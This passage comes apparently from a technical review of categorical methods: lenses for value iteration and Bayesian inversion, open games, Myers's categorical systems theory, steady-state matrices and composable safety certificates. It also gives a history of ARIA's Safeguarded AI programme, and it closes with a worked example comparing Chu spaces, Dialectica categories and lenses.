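After that, the values stay the same.

Value iteration alternates this update with policy improvement, which switches to the best action in each state according to the current V. Policy improvement does not come from a lens in the same way, because a lens sends each state to one successor and returns that successor's value, while choosing the best action requires comparing the successors of all the actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2024) confirms that no optic produces this step.

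The main theorem about value iteration is that it converges to the optimal policy. The usual proof first shows that every update shrinks the largest difference between two value functions to at most β times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore approach a single fixed point, and a separate argument about order shows that it is optimal. In 2022, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto observed that these facts would follow from the theory of optics if optics had a suitable distance and order, but they did not know whether this was possible. Their 2024 paper also leaves the metric details to future work. Their work therefore gives a new description of the algorithm but still relies on the usual proof of convergence.

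The later paper extends the description to agents that don't know T or U and have to learn from experience. Such an agent often keeps a table Q with a value for each action in each state. Suppose it receives a reward of 1, reaches a state whose two actions have values 2 and 5, and tries the first action to explore. With a discount factor of 0.9, the algorithm SARSA uses the action taken and moves the entry for the previous state and action towards 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Q-learning uses the best available action and moves the same entry towards 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. In the diagrams of Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, SARSA contains two copies of the same agent, while in Q-learning the second action comes from an internal policy that differs from the one the agent follows. They also cover methods that use neural networks, but they define Bellman operators only by example.

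Some practical work passed from game theory to reinforcement learning. The lens description of value iteration grew out of discussions about open games around 2016. In 2019 Hedges and Wolfram Barfuss used open-games software to run value iteration on a model of emissions cuts and climate collapse, and checked it against Barfuss's existing Matlab program.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning in Coalgebras* (2025) adapts an earlier account of backpropagation by Fong and colleagues, and treats a reinforcement learner as an arrow that composes with others in sequence and in parallel. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a decision process into components that can have different input and output states. Each component turns a value function on its output states into one on its input states, so joining components in series means composing these functions. If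 each component has discount factor γ, the formula implies that one component multiplies the difference between two value functions by at most γ, and two in series by at most γ². A loop of such components therefore has a unique value function. This contraction concerns maps between value functions, whereas the 2022 question was about a distance between the optics themselves.

### Bayesian inference

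A channel is a process with a random output, such as a noisy sensor. Bayes' rule inverts a channel from causes to observations, giving a channel from observations to causes. This inverse depends on a prior, which is the belief about the causes before the observation. A Bayesian lens therefore pairs a forward channel with a backward part that takes a prior and an observation and returns an updated belief.

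Smithe proves that the inverse of a composite channel is the lens composite of the inverses. In symbols, with † for the inverse and • for composition,

(d • c)†_π = c†_π • d†_{c•π}.

To invert channel c followed by channel d, we first invert d, using as its prior the distribution obtained by passing π through c. We then invert c, using π as its prior.

Suppose a bit X passes through a channel with an error rate of 0.1, which gives Y, and then through one with an error rate of 0.2, which gives Z. The prior on X is even, and we observe Z = 1. Inverting the whole channel at once takes two steps:

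1. Z equals X if both channels are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.
2. Since the prior is even, the probability that X = 1 is also 0.74.

The lens route inverts one channel at a time:

1. An even prior on X gives an even prior on Y.
2. Inverting the second channel gives a probability of 0.8 that Y = 1.
3. Inverting the first gives a probability that X = 1 of 0.9 if Y = 1, and of 0.1 if Y = 0.
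4. The average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

An even prior hides the hardest part of the rule, which is that the second channel has to be inverted using the probability of Y that the first channel produces. If X = 1 has a prior probability of only 0.2, then Y = 1 has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. When the second channel is inverted with that figure, both routes give about 0.42. Inverting it with an even prior would give about 0.56 instead.

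The equation can fail for observations with probability zero, because Bayes' rule then divides by zero and any inverse is allowed. Smithe therefore proves the equation except in these cases.

This is a theorem about probability. Smithe proves it separately for discrete and continuous probability, and also in an abstract setting that covers both, so category theory saves work within probability theory. However, the proof doesn't use a theorem from games or databases. Channels that have inverses also embed functorially in Bayesian lenses.

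Some results about database lenses can't apply to Bayesian lenses. Database lenses usually satisfy extra laws, such as the law that writing the same value twice has the same effect as writing it once. *Compositional Active Inference I* (2021) notes that Bayesian lenses generally break such laws. For example, with an even prior and an error rate of 0.1, one observation of 1 raises the probability that X = 1 to 0.9. A second independent observation of 1 is new evidence, so it raises the probability further, to about 0.99.

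### Statistical games and agents

Exact Bayesian inverses usually take too much computation, so practical systems approximate them. In *Approximate Inference via Fibrations of Statistical Games*, Smithe (2023) attaches a loss function to a Bayesian lens to measure how good the approximation is, and calls the result a statistical game. The loss depends on the prior and the observation. One example is relative entropy, which measures how far the approximate belief is from the exact one. If the exact probability of a hypothesis is 0.9 and the system uses 0.8, this loss is about 0.044.

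The loss of two games in sequence is the second game's loss plus the first game's loss averaged over what the second infers. For relative entropy, this sum is correct only if the system keeps its beliefs about the intermediate variable, Y. Two systems can disagree about Y and still agree about X, so discarding Y can hide an error. Smithe therefore modifies composition to keep a copy of Y.

Another loss is free energy, which is relative entropy plus a penalty for observations that were unlikely under the model. A system can compute it without knowing the exact inverse. Free energy is also central to active inference, a theory that describes perception and action as two forms of inference. In the theory, a system perceives by changing its beliefs to fit the evidence and acts by changing the world to fit its beliefs.

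Smithe first described an agent as a cybernetic system, defined as a "dynamical realisation" of a statistical game, roughly a physical process that carries out the game's inferences. In *Polynomial Life*, Smithe (2022) calls that notion ill-defined and replaces it with functors from statistical games to dynamical systems, but defers the proofs of the main results.

*Structured Active Inference* (Smithe, 2024) proposes that an agent is a controller for a generative model, which predicts observations from hidden states and actions. The agent and the model are formally dual, since the agent's actions are inputs to the model and the model's observations are inputs to the agent. In a Cartesian frame, duality swaps the agent with its environment. The interface between the agent and the model can change with the situation, as when someone closes their eyes and receives different sense data. Some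 agents manage other agents by changing how those agents are connected. The paper announces work in progress and sketches the main constructions in appendices.

Unlike a frame, this definition describes how an agent forms beliefs, but someone still has to decide which physical system to model as the controller.

The rule for adding losses in these games looks like reinforcement learning's Bellman equation, which adds the current reward to the expected value of what follows. Smithe suggests that algorithms for inference and reinforcement learning may therefore be more than superficially similar, but leaves the connection to future work. If the connection were proved, researchers could perhaps apply a theorem from one field to the other.

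### What the common syntax is good for

Any fact that is true of all lenses holds in every field that uses them. For example, composition is associative, so one can group the layers of a network, the stages of a game or the channels of a model in any way and get the same result. But facts this general are usually easy to prove directly in each field.

Convergence is more valuable, but it can't follow from the lens structure alone. The corridor's values converge after three updates, while best responses in matching pennies cycle forever. Gradient descent on p² with a step size of 1 sends p to p − 2p = −p, and then back to p. All three have lens descriptions, so a convergence theorem needs a further assumption, such as that the update is a contraction.

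Proponents value the syntax for other reasons. Capucci and colleagues emphasise that once the layers of a network are written as lenses, composition automatically sends every weight and gradient to the right place. Braithwaite, Hedges and Smithe (2023), in *The Compositional Structure of Bayesian Inference*, hope to use the lens structure to construct statistical inference with types as a guide. Smithe argues that standard models of a single agent with a fixed interface can't describe someone getting on a bicycle. Smithe also argues that typed policies would be easier to verify formally, which could help make artificial agents safe.

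To describe updates to one table entry at a time in their construction, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto had to make the Bellman operator return a change to the table instead of a new table. Methods based on neural networks need the same form because they work with gradients. This connection is better evidence that the construction is natural than the range of algorithms it fits, which Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto take as strong evidence. Range alone is weak evidence, since Chu spaces can represent groups and graphs too. They also expect the approach to suit several agents learning together, where reinforcement learning is already close to game theory.

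*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026), which comes from outside the program, describes the categorical literature as in principle the natural home for its framework. It uses elementary terms instead so that more people in control theory and reinforcement learning can read it. It also notes that existing categorical work treats the paper's three dualities only one at a time.

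## What does categorical systems theory add, and what was it funded to do?

Cartesian frames start from options, and open games start from strategies and payoffs. Categorical systems theory starts from something simpler, a thing that changes over time and that other things can affect and observe. A traffic light qualifies, and so does a population of rabbits. In the simplest case, which computer scientists call a Moore machine, a system consists of:

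- a set S of states;
- an output map r: S → O, which gives what the system displays in each state;
- an update map u: S × I → S, which gives the next state from the current state and an input.

The sets I and O form the system's interface. Everything outside the system affects it through I and observes it through O.

*Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems (Extended Abstract)* (Myers, 2020) gives a general definition that covers other kinds of change. If the update map returns a probability distribution over next states, the system is a Markov process with inputs. If it returns a rate of change, the system is a set of differential equations with adjustable parameters.

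### Wiring and comparing

Two systems can be parts of a larger one, or one can be a simplified version of the other. Myers uses a different kind of arrow for each relation.

The lenses introduced above wire parts into a larger system. In a lens from (I, O) to (I\*, O\*), the forward map f: O → O\* determines what the assembled system displays, and the backward map f′: O × I\* → I determines what its parts receive, given what they currently display and the outside input.

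Myers's example has rabbits and foxes. The rabbit population R grows at rate α, and predators eat it at rate β, so dR/dt = αR − βR. The fox population F breeds at rate γ and dies at rate δ, so dF/dt = γF − δF. The wiring sets β = cF and γ = kR, because more foxes eat more rabbits and well-fed foxes breed faster. The result is the standard predator-prey model:

dR/dt = αR − cFR and dF/dt = kRF − δF.

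The forward map of this lens outputs both populations, and its backward map uses them to compute β and γ. A system is also a lens, from (S, S) to (I, O), with r as its forward map and u as its backward map. Wiring up a system therefore means composing two lenses, by the same rule as for games and neural networks.

Charts do the comparing. A chart from (I, O) to (I\*, O\*) has maps a: O → O\* and a′: O × I → I\*. Both run forward, so a chart translates one system's outputs and inputs into another's. A map from system 1 to system 2 consists of a chart and a function φ between their states, such that

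r₂(φ(s)) = a(r₁(s)) and φ(u₁(s, i)) = u₂(φ(s), a′(r₁(s), i)).

For example, if both clocks count from 0, subtracting 12 from any hour above 11 maps a 24-hour clock to a 12-hour clock. Advancing an hour and then converting gives the same result as converting and then advancing. There is no map the other way, because the 12-hour clock returns to its starting hour after twelve steps and the 24-hour clock doesn't.

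Lenses and charts together form a double category, a structure with two kinds of arrow and squares that relate them. A square has a lens f₁ on one side, a lens f₂ on the other, and charts a and b that connect their inner and outer interfaces. It exists exactly when

b(f₁(o)) = f₂(a(o)) and a′(o, f₁′(o, i)) = f₂′(a(o), b′(f₁(o), i)).

A square requires that wiring and then translating give the same result as translating and then wiring. Suppose the 24-hour clock drives an alarm that rings only at 7. The 12-hour clock can't drive a matching alarm because it also displays 7 in the evening, so there is no square. If the first alarm rings at both 7 and 19, there is a square. The equations for a map of systems are the special case where both lenses are systems. Squares can be joined edge to edge, so a comparison of the parts extends to the whole whenever the wiring is compatible with the comparison.

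### Steady states by matrix multiplication

A steady state is a state that a given input leaves unchanged. Spivak (2015), in *The steady states of coupled dynamical systems compose according to matrix arithmetic*, shows how to find the steady states of a wired system without writing the whole system out. In one of the paper's examples, the first machine takes the inputs "true" and "false" and displays a colour:

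| State (display) | Next, on true | Next, on false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (blue) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 (red) | 2 | 3 |
| 3 (green) | 4 | 4 |
| 4 (blue) | 1 | 4 |

The second machine reads that colour and displays "up" or "down":

| State (display) | Next, on red | Next, on blue | Next, on green |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (up) | p | p | q |
| q (down) | p | r | q |
| r (up) | q | r | p |

For each machine, count the steady states for every input and display. On "true", the first machine has one steady state, 2, which displays red. On "false" it has two, 1 and 4, which both display blue. The rows of each matrix below stand for inputs and the columns for displays, with colours in the order red, blue, green:

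$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The product shows that five of the combined machine's twelve states are steady: (2, p) on "true", and (1, p), (1, r), (4, p) and (4, r) on "false". All five display "up". Spivak gives the right matrix but misreads it, assigning four of the five to "down" and all of them to "true".

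A pair (s₁, s₂) is steady exactly when the outside input leaves s₁ unchanged and the colour that s₁ displays leaves s₂ unchanged. For each colour, any suitable s₁ can pair with any suitable s₂, so the counts multiply. Summing these products over all colours gives the matrix product.

Spivak proves similar rules for other wirings. The matrix for two machines side by side is the Kronecker product of their matrices, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. The rule for feedback is to add up diagonal entries. Suppose the combined machine's display is fed back as its input. The closed loop has 1 + 0 = 1 steady state if "up" counts as "true" and "down" as "false", and 4 + 0 = 4 if the two are swapped.

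The reduction in size grows with the number of parts. Spivak considers a network of six neurons with three states each and four input wires that each carry one of two signals. A full table needs 2⁴ × 3⁶ rows, more than 11,000, while the counts of steady states fit in a 16 × 16 matrix. But the matrix leaves out everything else about the machine. For example, a machine that alternates between two states and one that cycles through three have the same count, because neither has a steady state.

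### Other behaviours

Myers extends Spivak's result by treating behaviours as maps. A steady state is a map from a machine with one state, one input and one output. In this case, the two equations for maps become r(s) = o and u(s, i) = s. A trajectory is a map from a clock that counts 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a periodic orbit is a map from a clock that returns to its start.

The main theorem covers every kind of behaviour that such a test system defines, provided the test system displays its entire state. Finding the behaviours of the parts and then combining them according to the wiring gives the same result as wiring up the parts first and then finding the behaviours of the whole. The matrix entries are now sets of behaviours instead of counts.

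If the proviso fails, combining the behaviours of the parts can miss a behaviour of the whole. In one example, a test system flips between two hidden states and always displays the same thing. The first part of a larger system flips between displaying 0 and 1, while the second part ignores it and always displays 0. The larger system looks constant from outside while it flips inside, so the test system maps to it. But the test system doesn't map to the first part, because that part's display changes.

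For differential equations, the theorem means that substituting before solving gives the same result as substituting after. Myers suggests that this could speed up simulations of large systems with many repeated parts, but leaves the idea to future work. The theorem doesn't make the predator-prey equations easy to solve, because solving for the rabbits separately means solving for every possible history of the fox population.

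The 2020 definition also had a technical flaw, which Lambert, Myers and Patterson (2026) explain in *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations*. It treated a certain kind of composition as strictly associative, but changing the brackets gives a result that is only isomorphic to the original. They credit the 2025 version of the theory with fixing this.

### The double operadic theory

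*Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) presents that version, which generalises two older approaches. The operadic approach assigns a set of systems to each interface and treats each wiring pattern as an operation that combines several systems into one. The other approach treats systems as arrows in a monoidal category, from an input to an output, much as compositional game theory treats open games.

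Neither approach originally had maps between systems. Researchers later added them to the operadic approach, but only between systems with the same interface. Even a steady state can't be described as a map under this restriction, because the one-state test machine has a different interface from the machine it maps to. Kenny Courser's extension of the second approach allows the interface to change. Libkind and Myers object that it obscures the wiring patterns and assumes that every interface divides neatly into inputs and outputs.

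They keep wiring patterns as separate objects and also allow maps between systems with different interfaces. A theory of systems then has two layers. The first is a double category of interfaces, wirings and interface maps. The second is a collection of systems and their maps, on which the wirings act. They formally call the second layer a "symmetric monoidal loose right module" over the first.

This definition covers more than Moore machines. Petri nets, the token diagrams used earlier for games, combine by gluing some of their places together. An electrical circuit has no natural direction from input to output, so its parts combine by sharing variables such as voltage. Libkind and Myers give general recipes that build a theory of each kind from simpler data. The recipes are functorial, so a suitable map between two sets of data yields a map between the resulting theories.

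Libkind and Myers call such maps "black-boxing" functors. They respect the wiring of systems but, like the matrices of steady states, may leave out much of what happens inside a system. Someone also has to find the data and the map in each case. *Colored Petri Nets are Monoidal Double Functors* (2025) studies Petri nets whose tokens carry data, and leaves as a conjecture that these nets fit into the double operadic theory. Libkind and Myers work with modules because they are easier to construct than algebras for double operads. The theory's name depends on their conjecture that there is a precise equivalence between suitable versions of the two.

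### Certificates that compose

Engineers usually need to know whether a system stays safe, and checking a large system all at once can be impossible. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed checking each part under assumptions about its surroundings, a method called assume-guarantee reasoning. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, put this method in categorical form. Their certificate for a Moore machine consists of a set of safe states, an assumption about inputs and a guarantee about outputs, and it is valid when two conditions hold:

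1. If the state is safe and the input meets the assumption, the next state is safe.
2. If the state is safe, the output meets the guarantee.

A wiring also needs a certificate. The parts' guarantees and the assumption about the outside input must together imply each part's assumption, and the parts' guarantees must imply the whole's guarantee. The main rule is that certified parts in a certified wiring form a certified whole.

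Suppose two machines each store and display a number. At every step, each machine replaces its number with the average of that number and its input. Call a number safe if it lies between 0 and 100. The assumption is that a machine's input is safe, and the guarantee is that its display is safe. Both machines have valid certificates, because the average of two safe numbers is safe. If each machine takes the other's display as its input, each guarantee satisfies the other machine's assumption, so both numbers stay safe. The argument isn't circular, because a display depends only on the current state, so safety at one step implies safety at the next.

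If the wiring doubles one of the signals, both machines keep their certificates, but a number up to 200 may arrive where the assumption allows at most 100. The wiring then has no certificate, and the pair is in fact unsafe, because if both numbers start at 100, one of them becomes 150 after a single step.

Capucci and Myers noticed that a certified Moore machine is itself a Moore machine, in a category whose objects are sets with a chosen condition on their elements. The rule for wiring certified machines is then the composition of lenses in that category. Under a second rule, a system inherits the certificate of any simplified model it maps to, so an engineer can check the simplified model instead.

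Their general theorem extends this construction to probabilistic systems and differential equations. For differential equations, the certificates include Lyapunov functions, which assign each state a number that falls as the system runs, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Finding such a function shows that the system settles down. If the system has inputs, the number only has to fall while the state is large compared with the input. For ds/dt = −s + i, the function s² falls whenever s is further from zero than i. Capucci and Myers express these functions as assume-guarantee certificates, so they compose by the same rule. The paper focuses on the algebra and leaves practical implementations to future work.

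The logic of these certificates is still being developed. *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS* (Nachmany, August 2026) describes a way to build formulas of regular logic into the double operadic theory of systems (DOTS). Regular logic can express properties such as having a state that the machine's update leaves unchanged. Nachmany's next steps include working through specific Moore machines and showing that a certificate holds exactly when the machine has the property.

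### Clocks for random systems

The counting clock does not work for systems with random updates, such as a machine that tosses a fair coin at every step. A map from the clock would have to assign one definite state to each time, but the update gives heads and tails equal probability, so no such map exists.

In *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories*, Lynch, Myers and colleagues (2026) solve this with a clock that produces a growing stream of random seeds, so the state at each time can depend on the seeds so far. Nobody had known whether a suitable clock existed. The paper proves that maps from this clock to a stochastic machine are exactly the behaviours that probability theorists already use, in which the machine's update rule gives the chances of the next state, given everything known up to that time.

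They construct a similar clock for nondeterministic machines, whose updates give a set of possible next states without probabilities. The clock generalises to time that follows the paths of a graph instead of a single line. In the stochastic case, only the systems can be random. The wirings and charts must be deterministic, so a noisy connection must be modelled as a system of its own.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

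Capucci and Myers did their work with grants from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. ARIA's £59 million programme Safeguarded AI began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use mathematical models and proofs to check what other AI systems produce. Baez (2025), in *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, compares the gatekeeper to a box that holds a powerful genie and lets its answers out only after checking them.

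Because the programme funded many formalisms at once, it also tested whether category theory could unite them. *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025) lists nine of its projects that use category theory, including string diagrams for random processes, a calculus for advanced probability, distances between behaviours, imprecise probability, Petri nets that switch between modes, and a programming language for category theory. Some teams planned from the start to connect their work with the others'. The probability calculus, for instance, was meant to contain other teams' formalisms or fit inside them.

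Myers's double categorical theory was the natural framework for joining them. *Category-theoretic systems theory* (Corfield, 2025) already put it at the centre of the programme's approach in February 2025. Later that year, in a comment on Baez's report of the meeting, Capucci described the category theorists' task as building a toolkit for modelling and verification. Capucci wrote that much of this combined existing methods and that the novelty was mostly in doing everything at once.

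The plan became narrower in November 2025. According to *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on Baez's blog Azimuth, Myers was supposed to integrate all the formalisms, which "would be a huge job", but most teams had now been cut off from the main project and could do as they liked. The remaining parts were software for programming with categorical concepts, the double operadic theory, and example applications such as coloured Petri nets. Baez wrote as an outsider and apologised in advance for errors. The teams that were cut off may have kept their funding. When Nora Ammann later replaced Dalrymple as director, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announced no changes to contracts, funding or objectives in the part of the programme that includes the theory teams.

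Baez also reported that Myers, Libkind, Capucci and others were to write a 300-page account of the whole framework by September 2026. A search in early December 2026 found no public copy, and Nachmany's August talk still used the 2025 paper as its reference. A private draft may exist, but outsiders can't yet check how much the team has integrated.

*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, still aims for a common language. It calls for a single "substrate" that can host differential equations, Markov processes, Petri nets and other modelling languages. Ammann bets that category theory can provide one, and compares it to the relational model of 1970, which became the basis for most databases. The thesis moves £18 million from training AI models to building tools, and makes cybersecurity the first application. Ammann attributes these changes to faster AI progress than expected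 and lower chances of international agreement on gatekeepers. The programme ends in late 2027.

None of these reasons concerns the mathematics, and Baez gives no reason for the narrowing, so the narrowing isn't evidence that the formalisms couldn't be united. But the programme did stop trying to join all of them and concentrated on one framework. The results so far bring certificates, random updates and nondeterministic updates into that framework, and the people behind them are mostly its developers and close collaborators.

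The programme did fund at least one theorist of agency, Vanessa Kosoy, who co-developed infra-Bayesianism. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list marks Kosoy's learning-theoretic project as closed, which may only mean that it finished, and Myers's project as active. The May 2026 thesis calls for a framework that includes uncertainty without known probabilities, the subject of infra-Bayesianism, but never mentions the theory.

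The programme did not aim to define agency. In *Towards a Foundation for General Systems Theory*, Myers lists the field's tasks as designing systems, analysing their behaviour, specifying what they should do, and checking that they do it. In Ammann's thesis, a specification might limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and a certificate is the evidence that a system meets the specification. Neither requires deciding whether part of the system is an agent. A neural network that controls a power grid is modelled as a continuous function. Myers's 2020 paper includes Markov decision processes, with actions as inputs and rewards as part of the update, but the definition does not specify who chooses the actions or whether they are chosen to obtain rewards.

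## What happens when one decision problem is written in all three languages?

The driver from the earlier examples gives the seaside road a score of 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun. The highway gets 5 in any weather, and the country road, once discovered, gets 6 in any weather. This problem is small enough that we can write it as a frame, an open game and a system, and check by hand what each version needs.

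### One driver, three descriptions

The two-row frame of scores describes a driver who picks a road before seeing the weather. A driver who looks outside first has more options, because an option is then a rule that assigns a road to each kind of weather. Two roads and three kinds of weather give eight rules. Both roads score 5 under cloud, so only four rows remain after merging duplicates:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
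|---|---|---|---|
| Always seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Always highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Seaside only in sun | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Seaside only in rain | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Even in this frame, the driver does not observe the weather in Garrabrant's sense. An observable set must contain all of a column's entries or none of them, and 5 appears in every column, so no set of scores separates rain from sun. Each world has to specify both the road and the weather, so the driver needs six worlds. Garrabrant similarly uses four worlds for an umbrella choice with two kinds of weather.

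The open game is a decision whose moves are the roads. If the driver can't look outside, a context is just a future k that gives each road a payoff, and each column of the two-row frame is one such future. In rain, for example, k(seaside) = 1 and k(highway) = 5. The frame lists three futures, while the decision covers every function from roads to numbers, including many that no weather produces. Unlike the frame, the decision also includes the rule that the driver maximises k. The best response is the highway in rain, the seaside road in sun, and either road under cloud. *The game semantics of game theory* points out that being a best response is a counterfactual condition. It depends on the payoff the other road would have given, so the driver's actual trip isn't enough to check it.

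If the driver looks outside first, the game needs wiring that sends one copy of the weather to the driver and another to the payoff table. A strategy is again one of the eight rules. When it is sunny, only the rule's choice for sun matters, so four of the rules are best responses. Two rules are best responses in every kind of weather, and they differ only in which road they choose when it is cloudy.

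The system needs a memory and a rule for updating it. Suppose the driver remembers yesterday's weather, and takes the seaside road if it was sunny and the highway otherwise. The state is the remembered weather, the input is today's weather, and the output is the road. The update replaces the remembered weather with today's weather.

| Day | Remembered weather | Road | Today's weather | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
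| 1 | Cloud | Highway | Sun | 5 |
| 2 | Sun | Seaside | Sun | 7 |
| 3 | Sun | Seaside | Rain | 1 |
| 4 | Rain | Highway | Cloud | 5 |
| 5 | Cloud | Highway | Sun | 5 |

The driver scores 23 in total but would have scored 27 by taking the seaside road every day. The definition of a system includes neither scores nor alternative rules, so it can't express this comparison. To recover the driver's options, we have to build eight machines, one for each rule, and wire each to a payoff table.

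### Adding a forecast

If the probabilities of rain, cloud and sun are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the seaside road is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.2 on average, against 5 for the highway. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the seaside road is worth 3.4. The matrix is the same in both cases, so the frame alone does not determine the best choice. The seaside road beats the highway exactly when sun is more than twice as likely as rain.

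We can add a forecast to the simplest open game by averaging the three futures into a single future k, with k(seaside) = 5.2 and k(highway) = 5. The best-response rule stays the same.

When the driver looks outside first, the same weather must determine both what the driver sees and the score. Under the first forecast, "seaside only in sun" is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 7 = 6. Drawing the weather separately for the driver and the score would give only 5.1. Random lenses risk this error because their forward map can run twice, and Bolt and colleagues found that simply putting probabilities into the lenses of an open game doesn't work.

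The driver who relies on yesterday's weather averages 5.1 if the weather on different days is independent, and would do better by always taking the seaside road. But weather often persists. Suppose each day repeats the previous day's weather with probability q, and otherwise follows the forecast. The driver's rule then averages 5.1 + 0.9q, which is better than always taking the seaside road once q is above 1/9. In the system, q fits naturally into the process that produces the inputs. A frame would need whole sequences of weather as its columns to represent this persistence.

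### The best road doesn't stay best

The obvious morphism from the two-road frame to the three-road frame sends each road to itself. Under the first forecast, the seaside road is worth 5.2 and is the better of the two. Its image is also worth 5.2 but is not optimal in the three-road frame, because the country road is worth 6.

Chu morphisms therefore don't preserve optimality, and a theorem about best responses doesn't carry over from one Chu space to another without further conditions. The equation that defines a morphism fixes the value of every option the morphism maps to, but doesn't constrain the other options. This fits van Benthem's result about which statements morphisms preserve. A morphism preserves "some option does well in every environment", but it need not preserve "this option is best", because that is a claim about all the options.

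The failure occurs even between closely related agents. The two-road driver is an additive subagent of the three-road driver, with the same environment and one fewer option. So an agent that does as well as possible within a commitment may do worse than it could have without it.

Changing the level of description can also change which option is best. Garrabrant and colleagues connect their framework to Leonard Savage's problem of small worlds, the question of what guarantees that the best act in a simplified decision problem is also best in a more detailed one. In their story, the seaside road makes the driver late only in rain, and the highway is always fast. If the worlds record only whether the driver is on time, the highway is best, since the driver is on time with probability 0.8 on the seaside road. If the view counts too, the seaside road is best under the first forecast. Coarsening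 is a functor, but it preserves the best choice only if the scores depend solely on what the coarse worlds record.

### When does optimality survive?

Let (g, h) be a morphism from C to D, and take a forecast for D's environment. The backward map h turns it into a forecast for C's environment, in which the probability of a column e is the total probability of all the columns that h sends to e. Averaging both sides of the morphism equation then gives

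V_C(a) = V_D(g(a)) for every option a of C,

where V is the expected score. This has two consequences:

- **Optimality always travels backward.** If g(a) is best in D, then a is best in C, because a better option in C would have a better image in D.
- **Optimality travels forward exactly when g reaches at least one of D's best options.** If g(a) is best in D, then a is best in C, and every other best option of C has the same value and so also maps to a best option of D.

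The condition for travelling forward depends on the forecast, but two stronger conditions work for every forecast. One is that g reaches at least one copy of every distinct row of D. Biextensionally equivalent frames meet this condition, so merging duplicates never changes which options are best.

The other condition is that for every option g misses, g reaches one that does at least as well in every weather. For example, a new road that always scored 4 would make no difference, because the highway is always better. A new road that always scored 5.1 would meet neither condition. Under the first forecast, the seaside road would still be best at 5.2, but under the second, the new road would beat both old ones.

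These conditions depend on the order of the scores, which the definition of a Chu morphism does not use. Hedges instead requires maps between open games to preserve best responses. When two games have the same inputs and outputs, a map between them also sends strategies to strategies and leaves play and coplay unchanged. Together, these requirements ensure that the map preserves Nash equilibria.

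To compare the two drivers in this way, we let both games output one of the three roads but give the first driver strategies for only two of them. A map can't change the play, so the only candidate sends each road to itself. That candidate fails in any future where the country road has the highest payoff, so no map exists. Hedges's definition excludes the map along which the theorem about the seaside road fails, but it doesn't make the theorem hold along that map. Anyone who proposes a map between two games has to check the definition's condition first.

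### From Chu spaces to lenses

Dialectica categories are a known link between Chu morphisms and lenses. They are named after *Dialectica*, the journal where Kurt Gödel published a consistency proof for a constructive version of arithmetic in 1958. Gödel translated formulas into statements about functions, and Valeria de Paiva later turned this translation into a kind of category.

An object of a Dialectica category is a matrix, as in a Chu space. We can think of its rows as attempted proofs and its columns as attempted counterexamples, with an entry of 1 if the proof survives the counterexample and 0 if it doesn't. To show that one claim implies another, we need a forward map that turns proofs of the first into proofs of the second, and a backward map that turns counterexamples to the second into counterexamples to the first. Matrices can also represent problems and their answers. Hirsh's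 *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* records that de Paiva presented Dialectica and Chu objects in this way at a May 2021 meeting of category theorists and AI safety researchers.

*Dialectica and Chu Constructions* (de Paiva, 2007) compares Chu spaces with two kinds of Dialectica category, here called Dial and DSets. In the table below, the source is (A, E, ·) and the target is (B, F, ⋆). The forward map g always runs from A to B. The last column counts the maps from the two-road driver to the three-road driver, using scores as entries.

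| | Backward map | Condition for every a and f | Number of maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu | h: F → E | a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f | 2 |
| Dial | h: F → E | a·h(f) ≤ g(a)⋆f | 44 |
| DSets | h: A × F → E | a·h(a, f) ≤ g(a)⋆f | 1,188 |
| Lens | h: A × F → E | None | 6,561 |

Dial uses the inequality mentioned earlier, and DSets also lets the backward map depend on *a*, as Gödel's translation of "implies" requires. Lenses have no such condition, and their objects are pairs of sets with no matrix. *The game semantics of game theory* describes lenses as the Dialectica category over a logic with only one truth value, where every inequality holds. Hedges credits the observation that lenses form a Dialectica category to a comment by Dusko Pavlovic.

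Every Chu morphism is also a map in Dial. A map in Dial becomes one in DSets if we let its backward map take a as an extra input and ignore it, and a map in DSets becomes a lens if we drop the matrices. Composition agrees at each step, so there is a functor from frames to lenses. But it sends the driver's frame to the pair (roads, weather) and discards every score, which is the information that made the frame a decision problem. There are 157,464 lenses from the three-road driver to the two-road driver, while Chu, Dial and DSets allow no maps in that direction, because neither of the two roads scores 6 or more in rain.

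### What the inequality preserves

Maps in Dial and DSets preserve guarantees, so if a road scores at least 5 in every kind of weather, its image does too. A similar property is useful for Petri nets, the token diagrams used earlier for games and systems. De Paiva describes a version with numbers as entries, where a map exists only if the second net's events need no more tokens than the first net's and produce no fewer. The second net can then simulate anything the first one does. De Paiva considers Dialectica maps suitable for this, but notes that having fewer Chu morphisms can also be an advantage.

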